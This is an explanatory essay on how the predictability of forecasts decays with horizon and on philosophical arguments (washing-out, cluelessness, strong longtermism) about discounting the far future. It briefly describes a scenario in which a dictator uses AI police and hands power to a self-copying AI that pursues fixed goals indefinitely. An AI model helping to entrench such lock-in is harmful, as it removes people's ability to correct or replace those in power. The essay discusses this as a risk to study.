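# How fast predictability decays, and whether AI agents and strategists should discount the far future for it

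## What it means for predictability to decay

Most forecasts get worse the further ahead they reach. A forecaster can say a good deal about tomorrow's weather and less about next week's, but can only say what is usual for the season about a particular day next year. Economies, elections, animal populations and the effects of a new law also become harder to predict further ahead, though at very different rates. For anyone who plans, the factual question is how fast predictability falls with time. The practical question is whether a planner who can foresee little of what will happen in fifty years should give outcomes that far ahead less weight when deciding what to do now.

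How far ahead a planner can usefully predict and how far ahead it should care are separate questions, though they are easily confused. An engineer who cannot tell whether a bridge will still stand in 2100 may care just as much about the people who would be on it. An answer to the first question settles the second only with some further argument.

### Skill and baselines

The forecast horizon is the time between making a forecast and the event or date it is about. To judge a forecast at a given horizon one needs a baseline, meaning a simple forecast that takes no special knowledge: the long-run average, the base rate (how often events of this kind happen) or "no change". Skill is the share of the baseline's error that the forecast removes:

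skill = 1 − (error of the forecast ÷ error of the baseline)

A perfect forecast has skill 1, a forecast no better than the baseline has skill 0, and a worse one has negative skill. Meteorologists have long used "skill" this way. The usual baselines are persistence (no change from the latest observation) and climatology (the long-term average), according to the World Meteorological Organization's guide to checking forecasts, on the site of its *WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research*.

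For forecasts that state a probability, the common measure of error is the Brier score: the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Suppose a forecaster gives rain a 70% chance. If it rains, the score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09; if it stays dry, it is 0.7² = 0.49. Lower is better, and someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, worked through ten actual rain forecasts. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster with no ability to tell one occasion from another could do no better than say 30% each time, which scores 0.21. The actual forecasts scored 0.095, a skill of 0.55. (Brier's original formula gives figures twice as large, because it adds up the errors for "rain" and "no rain".)

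Raw error without a baseline can make a forecaster look much better than they are, especially when the event is rare. In 1884 John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, published the results of 2,803 tornado forecasts, of which 96.6% were correct. Two months later G. K. Gilbert replied in print that always saying "no tornado" would have been correct 98.2% of the time, as Murphy (1996) recounts in *The Finley Affair*. Finley was wrong 95 times and the constant "no" would have been wrong 51 times, so Finley's skill against that baseline was about −0.86. The same problem arises with probability forecasts. If an event has a 1% chance of happening, a forecaster who always says 0% gets an average Brier score of 0.01, which looks excellent even though the forecasts contain no information. For this reason *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), a test of language models as forecasters, compares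 each model's score with that of a base-rate forecast that ignores the content of every question.

Skill and usefulness are still different things. Finley's forecasts caught 28 of the 51 tornadoes, while always forecasting "no" catches none. In *Evaluation of machine-learning and deep-learning SPEI drought forecasts against persistence across timescales*, Ahnaf and Sarkar (2026) trained five models to forecast drought indices in Bangladesh one to three months ahead. The forecast with the highest skill against persistence (repeating the last observed value) scored 0.439 but detected none of the 119 drought months. Another forecast, of an index averaged over twelve months, reached an accuracy of 0.872 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but persistence reached 0.850.

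### The shapes of decay

Plotting skill against forecast horizon gives a decay curve. The predictability limit is the horizon at which the curve reaches zero for every feasible method. Researchers can only estimate that limit from the methods they have tried. *Rolling-Origin Validation Reverses Model Rankings in Multi-Step PM10 Forecasting* (2026), a study of air pollution, reports the longest lead time, out of seven tested, at which a model still beats persistence, and warns that this is not a theoretical limit. A method can also perform worse than necessary. According to *Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables* (2026), existing weather simulations routinely perform substantially worse than climatology at long lead times, even though forecasters could easily use climatology instead.

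Ecologists use the vocabulary a little differently. *The ecological forecast horizon, and examples of its uses and determinants* (Petchey, Pontarp and colleagues, 2015) defines the "forecast horizon" as the distance at which forecasts stop being good enough. This is close to a predictability limit, except that the user chooses the threshold. The distance can be in time, in kilometres or in how distantly species are related. The paper also separates intrinsic predictability, which is what the best possible model of a system could achieve, from realised predictability, which is what a particular model does achieve. A short realised horizon may therefore mean only that the model is poor.

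The simplest curve is that of a series that returns to its mean. Suppose each year's departure from the average is 0.9 times the previous year's, plus a fresh random shock. The best forecast for h years ahead is then today's departure multiplied by 0.9^h. This forecast explains a share 0.9^(2h) of the variance, which is also its skill relative to forecasting the long-run average, while its skill relative to forecasting "no change" is (1 − 0.9^h)/2.

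| Years ahead | Skill against the long-run average | Skill against "no change" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| 25 | 0.01 | 0.46 |

The forecast is the same in both columns, but one falls and the other rises because the baselines differ. "No change" is an excellent guess for next year and a bad one for 25 years ahead, when today's departure from the average has almost no bearing on the outcome. This probably explains the odd result from Bangladesh. The index covered three months, so its value three months ahead shared no months with the last observed value. "No change" was therefore a weak forecast, and a model could remove nearly half of its squared error by staying close to the average and never warning of a drought. A decay curve means little unless the reader knows the baseline, and the long-run average is usually the right one for measuring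 how much today's information helps predict a distant date.

Real series do not always follow the formula. Diebold and Kilian, in *Measuring Predictability*, compare the error of a short-range forecast with that of a forecast ten years out. By that measure, US private investment is about 80% predictable one quarter ahead, 20% a year ahead and essentially unpredictable beyond two years. A simple mean-reverting series that was 80% predictable one quarter ahead would be about 41% predictable a year ahead, so investment lost predictability faster. But one component, investment in structures, was still more than 20% predictable five years ahead.

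A random walk has no mean to return to. Each period adds an independent shock to the current value, so the variance of the forecast error grows in proportion to the horizon, and the typical error grows with the horizon's square root. A forecast for 100 years ahead therefore misses by about ten times as much as a forecast for one year ahead. The best forecast is "no change", so no forecast can beat that baseline on average at any horizon. Because the long-run variance is infinite, Diebold and Kilian measure predictability by comparing a forecast at horizon j with one at a fixed, distant horizon k. For a random walk, predictability by this measure declines in a straight line, 1 − j/k, as j approaches k.

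Errors grow much faster in chaotic systems, of which the atmosphere is the best-known example. A small initial error δ₀ becomes δ₀e^(λt) after time t, where λ is the growth rate. If a forecast stops being useful once the error reaches some size Δ, it lasts for roughly

T ≈ (1/λ) × ln(Δ/δ₀)

Because of the logarithm, better measurement extends a forecast only slightly. If the error doubles every step, a thousandfold improvement in the initial measurement adds only about ten steps. Petchey and colleagues simulated an animal population with chaotic dynamics, using one run as the truth and a slightly different one as the forecast. The correlation between the two started near 1 and fell to near zero within 30 generations. When they added random births and deaths to the true population, the correlation dropped almost at once, however precisely they had set the starting point.

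Slow variables stay predictable for longer. If the yearly correlation in the earlier example were 0.999 instead of 0.9, skill against the long-run average would still be 0.82 after a century. National borders, the list of nuclear powers and the shape of a coastline behave somewhat like this over human lifetimes. The limiting case is a persistent state, a condition of the world that tends to last once entered, and extinction is the clearest example. Many systems mix fast and slow parts, so their predictability falls steeply at first and then slowly, as *Probabilistic Transformers* finds for weather once the fast part has become noise. A slow variable can be highly predictable even when experts have little chance to show skill over a forecast of "no change", and it is the predictability that matters to a planner.

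### Why comparing different questions can hide the decay

Formulas can describe how predictability decays in known processes, but measuring it for human judgement about politics, technology or the fate of a project requires collecting forecasts and waiting for the outcomes. The obvious way to analyse those forecasts, comparing average scores at different horizons, turns out to be misleading. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, examined 743 scored predictions by staff of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy about the grants they were recommending. The average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.217, against 0.25 for saying 50% every time, and the longer-range predictions were about as accurate as the shorter ones. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, analysed about 47,500 predictions from the public website PredictionBook and found that the average score improved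 from 0.162 for horizons under a year to 0.140 for horizons over five years. On Metaculus, a more formal site, it worsened slightly, from 0.151 to 0.169.

People choose what to forecast, so this finding is not evidence that the far future is as easy to foresee as the near future. Prieto suggests that staff may avoid long-range predictions on matters that look hopeless to predict, while much of the information for short-range predictions is already available. If so, the long-range set consists mostly of easy questions. The base rate may add to the effect. On PredictionBook, long-range forecasters gave fewer high probabilities, and events happened even less often than they predicted. Good Brier scores are easy to get on a set of events that mostly do not happen.

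Comparing forecasts on the same question removes much of the problem. *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, by the pseudonymous analyst niplav, analyzes data from the same two websites in three ways. Across all forecasts, the correlation between horizon and Brier score was close to zero, at 0.02 on Metaculus and −0.02 on PredictionBook. Across questions it was just as weak. Both sites showed the expected pattern only when niplav compared forecasts on the same question, which were generally more accurate closer to the date when the answer became known. The data could not show how far ahead forecasts become no better than chance. For PredictionBook, one fitted curve put that point at 18 years and another at 75 days. niplav has also warned that the analysis contained large mistakes in the past and might still contain some, so the direction of the result deserves more trust than the numbers.

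Some newer data sets are designed to allow this comparison. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) reports that part of the question set in ForecastBench, a benchmark for AI forecasters, has eight standard resolution dates, of which those at 7, 30 and 90 days had passed when the paper was written. The best example for longer spans is *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues. It uses forecasts from 1988 and 1997 in which experts judged the same items, such as whether a given country would declare itself a nuclear power, over 5, 10 and 25 years. The researchers chose topics that were neither trivial nor hopeless to predict, so their results cannot be generalized to world politics as a whole.

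The baseline for judging a forecast has to change with the horizon. An event with a 1% chance each year has about a 5% chance of happening within five years and a 22% chance within 25. A forecaster who gives exactly those figures will average Brier scores of 0.047 and 0.173, so the error more than triples even though both forecasts are correct. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, reviewed past long-range forecasting exercises and found that most can't be compared with a baseline at all, which rules out correcting their scores for this effect.

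### From predicting to caring

The forecasts discussed so far are state forecasts, which predict what the world will be like. A decision needs a causal forecast, which predicts what difference an action will make. An action's effect can be predictable even when the state of the world is not. Nobody can say whether it will rain on a given day next spring, but a builder can be confident that a roof will keep the room dry if it does, because the uncertainty about rain is the same with or without the roof. A predictable event can also be one that we can't change, such as an eclipse, which astronomers can predict to the second. Causal forecasts can also fail more fundamentally than state forecasts. Petchey and colleagues cite work by the ecologist Peter Yodzis, who modelled how a lasting disturbance, such as adding fish to a lake, affects the other species in a food web. Uncertainty about how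 strongly the species interact often left even the direction of the effect undetermined. Causal forecasts are also harder to check. We can check a state forecast by waiting, but we can never observe what would have happened without the action.

A planner's discount function is the weight it gives a benefit at each delay. The planner may give later benefits less weight for three different reasons. Pure time preference means counting a benefit for less only because it comes later. At 2% a year, a benefit in a century counts for 13% of the same benefit today. Hazard discounting means counting a benefit for less because something may prevent it from arriving. If a disaster that would cancel the benefit has a 1% chance of happening each year, the benefit has a 37% chance of surviving a century, but loses no value if it does. The third reason is that estimates of distant benefits tend to be less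 reliable. A careful planner pulls an unreliable estimate towards what it would have expected beforehand, a correction statisticians call shrinkage. Because this can look like impatience from outside, it is called as-if discounting.

Pure time preference, hazard discounting and discounting for noise can all produce the same discount curve, but they respond to different things. Better forecasting methods would weaken the case for discounting for noise but would not affect pure time preference. Protection against the disaster would weaken only the case for hazard discounting. Rapid decay in predictability is therefore directly relevant only to discounting for noise, and whether it supports giving the future less weight depends on how the planner formed its estimates.

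A planner also has two horizons that are easy to confuse. Its planning horizon is how many steps ahead it works out consequences, and its objective horizon is how far ahead the outcomes lie that its goal counts. A chess player may calculate five moves deep and care only about who wins, forty moves later. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns from rewards, the designer usually fixes the objective horizon with a discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1. The agent maximises

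r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The weights add up to 1/(1 − γ), and researchers call this sum the effective horizon: 10 steps for γ = 0.9, 100 steps for γ = 0.99. It is not a cliff edge. With γ = 0.99, the rewards that come after step 100 still carry about 37% of the total weight. How long that is in clock time depends on the length of a step, which may be a fraction of a second or a day. Nor does the number reveal the reason for it, since a γ of 0.99 has the same effect on the agent's choices as a 1% chance at every step that all further reward stops.

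There are five main views on what this means for planning. The most sceptical is that effects too distant to foresee cannot guide choice, so planners should ignore them. A second is that a few actions have lasting effects, chiefly by moving the world into or out of a persistent state, and that these effects deserve full weight however late they occur. A third, statistical view is that planners should care equally about all times but shrink each estimate according to its noise, so distant benefits usually count for less in practice. A fourth is that planners should keep the distant goal but plan only a few steps at a time, then act, look again and replan. The last is that designers should give AI agents only short-term goals, because such agents would be easier to keep under control.

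## The case that distant effects cannot guide choice

Some philosophers hold that effects too distant to foresee should play no part in choosing what to do now. In *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, Schwitzgebel argues that we cannot justifiably expect any action open to us to have a "non-negligible positive influence a billion or more years in the future". Longtermism is the view that in many decisions the best option is the one that is best for the long-term future. Schwitzgebel agrees with longtermists that people in the far future matter, and thinks planners should make humble guesses about the next thousand years. But he argues that somewhere between a thousand and a billion years out, good and bad effects become so hard to tell apart that planners should give them no weight.

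In *The scope of longtermism*, Thorstad makes a weaker claim that also applies to nearer dates: in many decisions, the expected long-term effects of the options are too small to outweigh the near-term ones. "Expected" means averaged over possible outcomes, weighted by probability.

### The washing-out argument

Both philosophers rely on some version of this argument:

1. The effects of an action spread and mix with countless other causes.
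2. The further they spread, the harder it is to tell whether they will do more good or more harm.
3. This foresight falls faster than the amount at stake grows.
4. The expected value of an action's distant effects therefore shrinks towards zero.
5. Planners should choose by expected value, so near-term effects should decide.

Premise 1 differs from the claim that effects die out, which the philosopher J. J. C. Smart made in 1973 when he wrote that remote consequences "rapidly approximate to zero like the furthermost ripples on a pond". Greaves rejects that claim in *Cluelessness*. Suppose someone stops to help an old woman across the road. Both of them then get everywhere slightly later that day, and delay other people by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a few seconds are enough to change which child. Everything the child goes on to do is then partly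 an effect of the help. The actual good and bad effects are also unlikely to cancel out. If each is an independent step up or down, the total is a random walk, and after 10,000 steps it is typically about 100 steps from zero.

Cancellation is much more plausible in expectation. Helping the old woman might lead to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, but walking past her might do so just as plausibly. Someone who gives the two possibilities the same probability can drop both from the calculation. Greaves calls such cases "simple" cluelessness and thinks they pose no problem for choice.

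This reasoning assumes that two possibilities deserve equal probability when the evidence favours neither. Applied without limits, that principle contradicts itself. Someone who knows nothing about a book's colour would have to give red a probability of 1/2, because the book is either red or not, and also 1/10, because red is one of ten colours. The philosopher James Lenman therefore rejects the cancellation. Greaves replies that some restricted form of the principle must be right, since the statistics of medical trials depend on it, and that mirror-image stories are a clear case for using it. That seems right for the old woman, because helping her is no more connected with dictators than not helping her is.

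Thorstad gives three grounds for premise 2. First, few studies have checked forecasts made 20 to 30 years ahead, and Thorstad knows of none for centuries or millennia outside a few scientific fields. Second, professional forecasters are mostly unwilling to look that far ahead. Third, value depends on many things. It may be fairly easy to predict how many malaria deaths a programme will prevent, but the programme's total value also depends on population, economic growth and how governments respond. With so little evidence, Thorstad argues, a planner should stay close to the starting point of complete ignorance, which is an even balance of good and bad. Rome's destruction of Carthage, for example, still affects our lives, and even now it is very hard to say whether for better or worse. The second ground is the weakest, since forecasters might avoid such forecasts only because nobody will be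 around to score them.

Thorstad also argues that large lasting effects are improbable to begin with, which he calls rapid diminution. Half a century after American bombing in Japan and Vietnam, researchers found no significant differences in population, poverty or consumption between the most and least heavily bombed areas. This is good evidence that some large shocks fade, though Thorstad allows that the atomic bombs also ended a war. To show how fast probabilities can fall, he supposes that an action's long-term effects follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve with a standard deviation of ten lives. The chance of an effect of more than fifty lives is then less than one in a million. This result depends heavily on the choice of curve, because rare and enormous effects dominate the average if the probability of an effect falls more slowly than its size grows.

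The argument therefore depends mostly on premise 3. Suppose an action will eventually do either good or harm of size S, and the chance of harm is p. The expected effect is S × (1 − 2p). If a trillion lives are at stake, a 49.9% chance of harm still gives an expected gain of two billion lives. Schwitzgebel sees this difficulty and makes a stronger claim, that we have no justified basis for leaning either way. He supports it with deliberately outrageous arguments that look about as good as the longtermist ones. In one, a nuclear war has a 5% chance of destroying humanity but otherwise frightens the survivors into caution, cutting the risk of extinction from 2% to 1.9% a century. Humanity's chance of lasting 10,000 years then rises from 13.3% to 14.0%. He does not recommend the war. The example shows how easily one can produce such numbers, but two weak arguments on opposite sides need not be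 equally weak, and with a trillion lives at stake a very small difference would matter.

Schwitzgebel also argues that even if we can guess the direction of an effect, it will still be negligible. For a donation today to bring about good lives in a billion years, an unbroken chain of events has to connect them. If the chain has a 50% chance of breaking each century, the chance that it lasts is less than 1 in 10^1,000,000. He then makes much more favorable assumptions. He supposes a 1% chance that surviving the next 10,000 years nearly ends the risk of extinction and locks in good values, followed by a 1% chance of failure every million years. The chance of success is then about four in ten million. He considers this crippling too, but a trillion lives at those odds are still worth about 430,000, before allowing for the chance that this particular donation tips the balance. Under the more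 favorable assumptions, then, whether the effect is negligible depends mostly on that last chance, which concerns the next 10,000 years. Defenders of distant planning therefore focus on persistent states, where the chance of a break is low.

Thorstad adds that options with huge long-term value may exist without being open to any planner in practice. Perhaps treating seventeen particular children for blindness, on exactly the right days, would change the course of history. A donor with $5,000 can't identify those children, so the donor's actual choice is between half a dozen charities.

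### A health grant, a century later

Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, compares the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets, with the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants critically ill children's wishes. At the costs he quotes, about $4,500 to save a young child's life and $7,500 to grant a wish, $1 million would save roughly 220 lives or grant 130 wishes. Suppose the nets are ahead by the equivalent of 200 lives, but choosing them also changes population and politics in ways that, a century later, do either good or harm worth 2,000 lives (an invented figure).

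| Chance that the later effect is harmful | Expected later effect (lives) | Total advantage of nets (lives) |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | +400 | +600 |
| 50% | 0 | +200 |
| 55% | −200 | 0 |
| 60% | −400 | −200 |

If distant effects wash out, the chance of harm is close to 50% and the donor should buy nets. About half the time, the result will be 1,800 lives worse than if the donor had paid for wishes, but nobody can tell in advance whether this will happen. The chance of harm need not be exactly 50%, since nets remain the better choice at any chance below 55%. That threshold depends on the stakes, however. If the later effect were worth 200,000 lives, a 50.05% chance of harm would cancel the advantage of the nets.

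### When unknown effects do not cancel

Distributing bed nets differs from helping someone across the road because there are specific reasons to expect particular long-term effects. Greaves calls a case "complex" when there are reasons to think one option's unforeseeable consequences will tend to be better than another's, reasons to think they will tend to be worse, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other.

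The nets fit this description well. Saving children adds to the population directly, but parents who expect their children to survive may have fewer of them. Mogensen cites some studies that find the fall in births fully offsets the effect on population, and others that find it does so only partly. It is also unclear which result would be better, since a larger population may put more strain on the environment but also produce more inventions. Clinics paid for by foreign donors may also weaken the pressure on governments to provide health care. No equal and opposite arguments balance these, so nothing justifies a probability of exactly 50% over 45% or 55%. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) goes further and argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails, which would make symmetry harder to claim even for trivial acts.

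One response is to represent the donor's beliefs by a range of probabilities. If the evidence supports anything from 40% to 60%, the total advantage of the nets runs from −200 to +600 lives, and no value in that range is better supported than the others. Mogensen combines this with the maximality rule, under which an agent prefers one option to another only if it does better under *every* probability in the range. The donor then has no preference and may choose either charity. Mogensen argues that impartial concern for the good does not settle the question, and he does not recommend paying for wishes.

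Mogensen's own argument concerns effects much more than a century away. A change in the risk of human extinction as small as a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point could decide the comparison, and nobody knows whether bed nets raise or lower that risk. He admits that he cannot prove that a rational donor's range must be wide enough to include both answers, and that this step rests largely on intuition. The maximality rule can also permit someone to pass up a guaranteed gain. Suppose someone thinks the chance of rain is anywhere between 30% and 70%. One bet pays $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't, and a second pays $15 if it doesn't rain and loses $10 if it does. Taking both guarantees $5, yet the rule permits refusing each in turn. Mogensen accepts this as a fault but finds the rival rules no better overall.

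The traditional alternative is to settle on a single probability anyway. Lewis (2023) discusses this approach in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, and accepts that the unknown consequences are unlikely to cancel out and will probably matter more than those we can assess. A single probability always yields a decision, but a donor who settles on 53% will buy nets while one who settles on 57% will pay for wishes, and it is hard to see what evidence about the next century could favor one figure over the other.

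DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, adds a further problem to that of conflicting arguments. Planners have not thought of some possible consequences at all, and they understand others too coarsely to evaluate them. His first premise is that to prefer an action on impartial grounds, one needs reason to think that an idealised version of oneself, able to add up all the consequences, would give it a higher expected value than the alternative. The second is that one has no such reason if one's understanding of the consequences is coarse enough. The third is that our understanding of any action's total consequences is that coarse. He concludes that impartial concern for consequences never justifies preferring one action to another, though honesty and compassion can still guide us.

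One reply is that unknown consequences must balance because we know nothing about them. DiGiovanni answers that discovering a new consideration should change our beliefs about those still undiscovered, which breaks the balance. This does not quite show that it was wrong to assume a balance before the discovery, since a forecaster can expect to change their mind without knowing in which direction. But people who try to improve the far future have already made several discoveries that reversed earlier conclusions, so an exact balance today would be a coincidence.

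A more serious worry is that the argument proves too much. Choosing a job, having a child and going to war all involve good arguments on both sides and no agreed way to weigh them. Greaves points out that most people make such choices without feeling paralysed, but she leaves open whether the worry about charity is equally misplaced. DiGiovanni argues that everyday decisions differ because we understand the mechanisms fairly well and have succeeded in similar situations before. That distinction is reasonable but a matter of degree, and *The Train to Arbitraryland*, a reply to him, objects that it is unclear where understanding becomes too coarse for a best guess.

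### Why a discount rate fits neither conclusion

Washing out implies that the far future contributes about zero to a decision, while cluelessness implies that its contribution has no definite size and perhaps no definite sign. The two conclusions cannot both hold for the same effect, and evidence for one can count against the other. If Thorstad is right that large lasting effects are improbable, the donor has less to be clueless about. With 200 lives at stake a century from now instead of 2,000, the range from 40% to 60% changes the total by only 40 lives either way, and the nets remain the better choice across that range.

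A discount rate would also favor the nets. At 2% a year, the later effect shrinks from 400 lives either way to about 55. But the donor would be giving later people less weight without having learned anything about population or politics. The same rate would also reduce the weight of a harm certain to occur in a century, such as poison from a container known to leak by then, and neither argument supports that.

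In *Don't make moral calculations based on the far future*, a popular version of his argument in The Latecomer, Schwitzgebel writes of discounting the well-being of people a billion years from now "all the way to zero". A constant discount rate never reaches zero. His reason for discounting is our ignorance of distant effects, so the discount should not apply where we can predict them. In the academic paper, he concedes that if some available action would obliterate the Earth, we could reasonably expect it to make the billion-year future worse. His broken-chain argument comes closest to an ordinary rate, since a 50% chance of failure each century amounts to hazard discounting at about 0.7% a year, but the rate would still differ from one action to another.

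*The Cluelessness Horizon Argument* (2026) recommends that a clueless planner leave distant effects out of the choice. It argues that consequences we can't estimate still matter, but they can't give us reasons to act, any more than events beyond our influence can, so we should choose by the rest. DiGiovanni objects that there are many ways to divide up an action's effects. A donor might set aside everything except the lives saved, or everything except some possible future that the donation makes less likely, and get opposite answers. The essay replies that only outcomes whose likelihood we can meaningfully estimate should count. This rules out many arbitrary divisions, but ignoring the far future is still a judgment about it. A donor who buys nets for the sake of the 200 lives acts as if the chance of later harm were below 55%, and needs an argument for acting that way when the evidence doesn't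 support that number.

Schwitzgebel's remaining argument has the same gap. It starts from the possibility that the universe lasts forever. Every action would then have infinitely many good and bad effects, and infinity minus infinity has no defined value. Even a 0.1% chance of such a universe leaves an action's expected total undefined. This applies to buying nets as well as to plans for the far future, so a planner needs some other reason to exclude distant effects before near-term effects can guide choice.

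### What evidence would weaken the view

Thorstad describes asteroid detection as a case that may escape the washing-out argument. Since the 1990s the Space Guard Survey, a set of projects funded by the US Congress, has mapped about 95% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide, for $70 million. Astronomers have a good record of long-range prediction and can model the damage from an impact. Extinction would be permanent, and judging its value mostly requires deciding whether humanity's survival is good.

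Thorstad estimates that the survey costs $7 per expected life saved, but the assumptions behind that estimate imply about $42,000. They are one such impact every 6,000 centuries, a one-in-a-million chance that an undetected one causes extinction, and at least 10^13 future people. The $7 appears to leave out the small chance of an impact. Charities that save lives now do so for several thousand dollars each, so the survey is more cost-effective than they are only if the future holds roughly ten times more people than the assumed minimum. Many estimates of the future population are far higher, up to 10^55.

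More cases like this would weaken the washing-out argument, especially outside astronomy. So would a record of correct forecasts, made decades in advance, about whether an action would do more good than harm. The record would not have to be impressive if the stakes were large, since even a small difference between the chances of good and harm can then matter. The cluelessness argument would weaken if planners came to understand the mechanisms better, or stopped finding considerations that reverse their conclusions. For the health grant, useful research would cover how child survival affects births and how outside funding affects governments, and would not have to predict the next century in detail. If it narrowed the chance of later harm to between 46% and 54%, the nets would be ahead by 40 to 360 lives, and the donor would have a definite reason to buy them.

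## The case that some distant effects stay predictable

The washing-out argument may not apply to asteroid detection, because extinction is permanent, and we can know that without predicting anything else about the far future. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021; also in *Essays on Longtermism*, 2025), Greaves and MacAskill build a general argument on cases like this. They accept that the effects of some decisions wash out, but claim that a few decisions are exceptions and that these are among the most important we face.

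The argument requires at least two persistent states of the world, one much better than the other. The world must not have settled into either yet, but might in the foreseeable future, and some action available now must change the chance that it ends up in the better one. If so, the action's expected effect can't fade quickly, because the states are persistent by definition. A planner then has to judge which state the action makes more likely, how long the states last and which is better, but needs to know almost nothing else about the distant future.

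### Which states last

Greaves and MacAskill count both humanity's survival and its extinction as persistent states. Estimates of the average lifespan of a mammal species range from half a million to six million years. Greaves and MacAskill think technology makes humans better able to survive than other mammals, though they note that it also creates new ways to die out.

The other main example is lock-in, in which one set of rulers or values becomes practically impossible to dislodge. Human regimes end partly because rulers die and subjects rebel. Greaves and MacAskill imagine a dictator who is the first to develop AI far more capable than people at almost everything. He uses AI police and an AI army to prevent revolts, then hands power to an AI that shares his goals, does not age and can copy itself. In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue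 that institutions run by AI could pursue fixed goals for millions and perhaps trillions of years. Their claim is about what the technology would make possible, and no existing institution comes close to testing it. Lock-in also matters to people who don't think the absence of future generations is bad in itself, because a locked-in future could contain as many people as any other, living much worse lives.

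Most actions do not fit the pattern. Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, points out that an action has a lasting effect only if things would have stayed different without it. If a country passes a good law that stays in force for 500 years, but would otherwise have passed it 20 years later, passing it early made a difference for only 20 years. He therefore suspects that reforms of institutions and values have less lasting effects than preventing extinction, since people can undo them or achieve them later anyway. Similarly, Toby Ord writes in his chapter summary in Tremlett's *Summary thread* (2025) that the value of bringing progress forward does not grow with the length of humanity's future.

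Smaller catastrophes may have effects as lasting as extinction's, however. In the same thread, Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden consider a catastrophe that kills 10% of the population. If the population later recovers, less than 10% of future lives are lost. But the population models they examined do not guarantee a recovery. Without one, preventing the catastrophe would protect as many future lives, for each present life saved, as preventing extinction.

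### Why late benefits keep their weight

Even a permanent difference is worth little to a planner with a pure time preference. At a rate of 1% a year, one death today outweighs about 20,000 deaths a thousand years from now. Greaves and MacAskill say their argument would fail with even a modest positive rate, and they assume a rate of zero. In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley give the principle behind that assumption, which is that how much an outcome matters morally does not depend on when it happens.

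The 2021 essay supports a zero rate mostly by appealing to agreement. Almost all moral philosophers accept a zero rate, but only 38% of the specialist economists in one survey did. Some philosophers think we are permitted to favor our contemporaries, much as we favor our friends. Greaves and MacAskill reply that this is unlikely to justify enough discounting to defeat their argument. The appeal to agreement is not strong, but few people would defend the 20,000 deaths, and any constant rate above zero has the same consequence if the delay is long enough.

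### How long a difference has to last

With pure time preference set aside, a planner still has to allow for events that cut a lasting difference short. Tarsney models this by comparing two ways to spend $1 million. One is a public health programme that saves about 333 lives, or 10,000 years of healthy life. The other reduces the risk of human extinction, and he counts only the benefits that come more than 1,000 years from now. The model works as follows:

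- In a thousand years' time the world will be in one of two states: either an intelligent civilisation exists or none does.
- The grant raises the chance of the better state by a small amount, p.
- After that, events that cancel the difference happen at a rate of r a year. A later extinction would cancel it, and so would the rise of a new civilisation to replace a dead one.
- Until the first such event, being in the better state is worth an extra v each year.

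The chance that no cancelling event has happened after t years is e^(−rt). If v stays the same every year, the expected value of the grant is

p × v × ∫ e^(−rt) dt = p × v × (1/r)

where the integral runs over all future years. (Tarsney stops it after 500 million years, when the Sun may make the Earth uninhabitable, but this hardly matters unless r is extremely small.) The difference therefore counts as if it lasted exactly 1/r years and then stopped. If r is 1 in 100, the total weight is 100 years, and less than 0.01% of it lies beyond the first thousand. If r is 1 in 10,000, the total weight is 10,000 years and 90% of it lies beyond the first thousand. A pure time preference would simply add to r, so at 1% a year the total could never exceed 100 years, however stable the state.

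Tarsney chooses cautious values for the rest. He sets v at 6 billion years of healthy life a year, roughly what humanity enjoys now. For p, he supposes that if all of humanity worked only on survival for a thousand years, it would raise its chance of surviving that millennium by at least one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour, so p is 2 in 100 trillion. Multiplying p by v gives 0.00012 years of healthy life for each year that the difference lasts. The difference must last 83 million years on average to match the 10,000 years from the health programme, so r must be below about 0.000000012. Tarsney calls this requirement extremely demanding. The annual chance that another intelligent species evolves on Earth and replaces us could alone exceed that limit.

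If humanity instead settles other stars, spreading in all directions at a tenth of the speed of light, the number of stars within reach grows with the cube of time. Tarsney assumes that each star supports 300 million people on average. The integral of t³e^(−rt) is 6/r⁴, so while cubic growth continues, a tenfold fall in r makes the grant 10,000 times more valuable.

| Assumptions | Highest r at which the extinction grant wins | Average duration needed |
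|---|---|---|
| Humanity stays on Earth, cautious values | 0.000000012 | 83 million years |
| Humanity stays in the Solar System, p = 1 in 10 billion, v 100 times larger | 0.006 | 170 years |
| Humanity settles the stars, cautious p | 0.000135 | 7,400 years |

The astronomer Martin Rees gave humanity a 50% chance of surviving the century, the most pessimistic academic estimate of near-term risk that Tarsney knows of. That implies a risk of about 0.7% a year. If that rate continued indefinitely, the grant would not win in any of the three cases. But Tarsney sees no clear reason to rule out rates so low that they would be negligible for trillions of years.

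Even if the answer were favorable, a planner would not have to think about all of those years. If humanity settles the stars and r is 1 in 100,000, the grant is worth about 33,000 times as much as the health programme, and 99% of that value arises within about a million years. Tarsney therefore suggests that longtermists should perhaps think in thousands or millions of years rather than billions or trillions.

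### Uncertainty about r and the problem of tiny probabilities

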